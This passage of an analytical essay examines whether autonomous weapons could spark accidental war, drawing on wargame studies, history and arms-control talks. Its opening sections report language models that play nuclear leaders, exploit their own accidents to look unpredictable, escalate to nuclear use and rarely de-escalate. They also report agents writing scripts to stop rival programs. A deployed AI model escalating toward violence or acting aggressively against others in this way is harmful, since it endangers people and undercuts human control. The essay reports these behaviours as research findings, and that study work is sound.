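Newer studies use real AI systems, but in the role of political leaders rather than weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident, so the other side faced the same problem as the second navy in the strait.

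At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. The models sometimes tried to take advantage of their own accidents. One reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. In two games an accident turned a move by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, but the model had already escalated to a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

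After one model made a nuclear threat or attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 64–86% of their games, depending on the model.

These rates may depend as much on the games as on the models. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. The AI players repeatedly found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the objective made the difference. But they ran each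 version only a few times, and their players could write any move they liked while Payne's chose from a list, so they cannot rule out other explanations. Similarly, in Vending-Bench, a model that usually made peace with colleagues behaved worse when its task was to out-earn rivals. An army would presumably give its systems objectives closer to winning than to keeping the peace.

The models' answers are also inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries in the deciding role. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of their answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43% of the prompts. Nobody could estimate a loop gain reliably from a few tests of such a system.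 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no method yet exists for verifying whether a model's decisions in military use will lead to catastrophic escalation.

None of these experiments tests machines that react to each other within seconds. That seems most likely to happen first in cyber defence, because a network attack arrives almost instantly and doesn't use up ammunition. According to Altmann and Sauer, Robert Work said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare". There is little public evidence about automated cyber defences that strike back at one another. The closest may be Anthropic's language experiment, in which agents wrote scripts to find and stop rival programs, though they were competing for a test server.

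### Doubts about accidental war

Many historians doubt that wars ever begin by accident. Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war since the seventeenth century and concluded that leaders choose to go to war, though they often misjudge how long and bloody the fighting will be. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) draw on his work to argue that a military mishap may serve as a pretext for war but does not cause it.

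The usual historical comparison is 1914, when European armies mobilised in response to one another until they were at war. Quackenbush (2023) reports that modern research attributes that war to deliberate choices, and argues that theories of deterrence and bargaining should stop assuming that wars can start by accident. In Marc Trachtenberg's account of the crisis, reviewed in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on the war's origins, German, Russian and French leaders all thought in terms of preventive war, fighting now because the enemy will be stronger later. The British historian Michael Howard adds that almost everyone before 1914 considered war an acceptable way to settle disputes, and that leaders who did not think so would have handled the crisis very differently. On this view, Richardson's equations describe how arms accumulate but do not model the decision to use them.

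Leaders who want to avoid war have often let provocations pass. An essay from CNAS (2024), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, cites the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and the US government held off on retaliating. The essay concludes that truly inadvertent wars are rare.

Restraint may be easier still when nobody has died. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with a US drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. The change of mood in RAND's game after the first human deaths fits this pattern.

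Governments may take more risks with machines because they have less to lose. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review of real operations by the US research organisation CNA, finds that unmanned systems can increase both deliberate and inadvertent escalation. Drones could make clashes more frequent but each clash less dangerous, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

The comparison with markets is also weak because a price can climb into the millions without using anything up, whereas an attack needs weapons within range, someone with the authority to fire them, and time to reach the target. In the strait, the loop gain was well above 1, yet the fighting stopped after 50 seconds because the drones had run out of missiles. Somebody would have to send more forces to turn that battle into a war. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) similarly objects that common fears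 about autonomous weapons overlook the wider process by which militaries decide to use force. It judges the risks behind these fears to be low, but it measures risk by civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces, not by the chance of starting a war.

### How delegation could remove the brakes

The restraint in past crises came from people who, as in 1962 and 2019, had time to decide against retaliating. A commander who switches a swarm to automatic has already authorised it to fire, and stationing it near the enemy removes most of the travel time. The rarity of accidental wars is therefore good evidence that human control works, but weak evidence about what would happen without it. Sceptics can answer that leaders also choose how much to delegate, and that most would stop well short of letting software start a large offensive.

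Even a machine battle that does not become a war by itself can be dangerous, because it can change what leaders decide afterwards. Altmann and Sauer note that swarms could attack radar antennas, command systems and the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. A government that lost some of its warning radars in the first minute would be less able to check whether a larger attack was coming, and would have more reason to fear waiting. That would worsen the lack of trustworthy information that Fearon sees as an obstacle to peace. Blainey's distinction between a pretext and a cause is less useful here, because the clash would change leaders' beliefs, not just give them an excuse.

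Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the Flash Crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. Governments have hotlines, such as the one the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a call takes minutes and works only if each side believes the other.

Leaders might delegate decisions to machines even though they understand the risk of accidental war. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports experiments on how people judge nuclear threats, and its results suggest that automating a threat can make it more credible. Fear of losing control might still deter some governments from delegating.

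The evidence that machines could start an unintended battle with each other is much stronger than the evidence that they could start an unintended war. The battle requires only that two countries place fast, autonomous weapons close together and program them to answer fire with more fire. It would become a war only if the governments then kept fighting, and governments have often chosen not to when they had time to think and a fairly clear idea of what had happened.

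### Military rules and agreements

US policy does not require a person to approve every attack. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that keeping humans "in the loop" has never been the official rule, although senior American officers often say that they should stay there. The directive he helped to write in 2012, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, and DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to start work. A single command could give all US drones the same limits on how they return fire, and it could also bring them into service faster.

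Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have done so in some form, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep that control. Sixty countries have also endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

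The same article proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. The 1972 agreement does not cover uncrewed craft. A May 2024 article from CNAS notes that the Russian fighter in the Black Sea incident dumped fuel and flew in front of the American drone, which would have broken the rules if the drone had carried a crew. New rules could, for example, set minimum distances between swarms to give their software more time to check an ambiguous signal.

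It may be worth following such rules even if the other side refuses. Experts who played a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution reached that conclusion about China, according to Breaking Defense. Richardson's model supports it, because one side's weak reactions can offset the other's strong ones. If one navy in the strait still answered every missile with two, but the other fired only two missiles for every five it received, the gain over a full round would be 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the exchange would die out. However, this restraint would leave the second navy worse off if the attack turned out to be real.

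Talks on binding rules have gone slowly. The main forum is the UN convention on certain conventional weapons in Geneva, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In October 2026 a Peruvian diplomat proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, leading to a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Later that month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But at the November conference the members could not agree to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. The members settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, which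 allows drafting to begin but may lead to no legal obligations, according to the Guardian's account as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

Altmann and Sauer would prefer a ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions without a person. They also considered a narrower deal for the leading military powers to keep their swarms apart and not target nuclear weapons. That would directly address the risk of a flash war, but they thought no country with such weapons would accept the loss of military power.

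Any agreement would be hard to check. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and the only difference may be a setting that its owner can change back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest sealed recorders that store what each weapon's sensors detected and what its operators ordered, so that inspectors could later examine a suspected violation. After a clash like the one in the strait, both governments could learn from the recorders that it began with a glint of sunlight, but only if they opened them before deciding how to respond and believed what they found.
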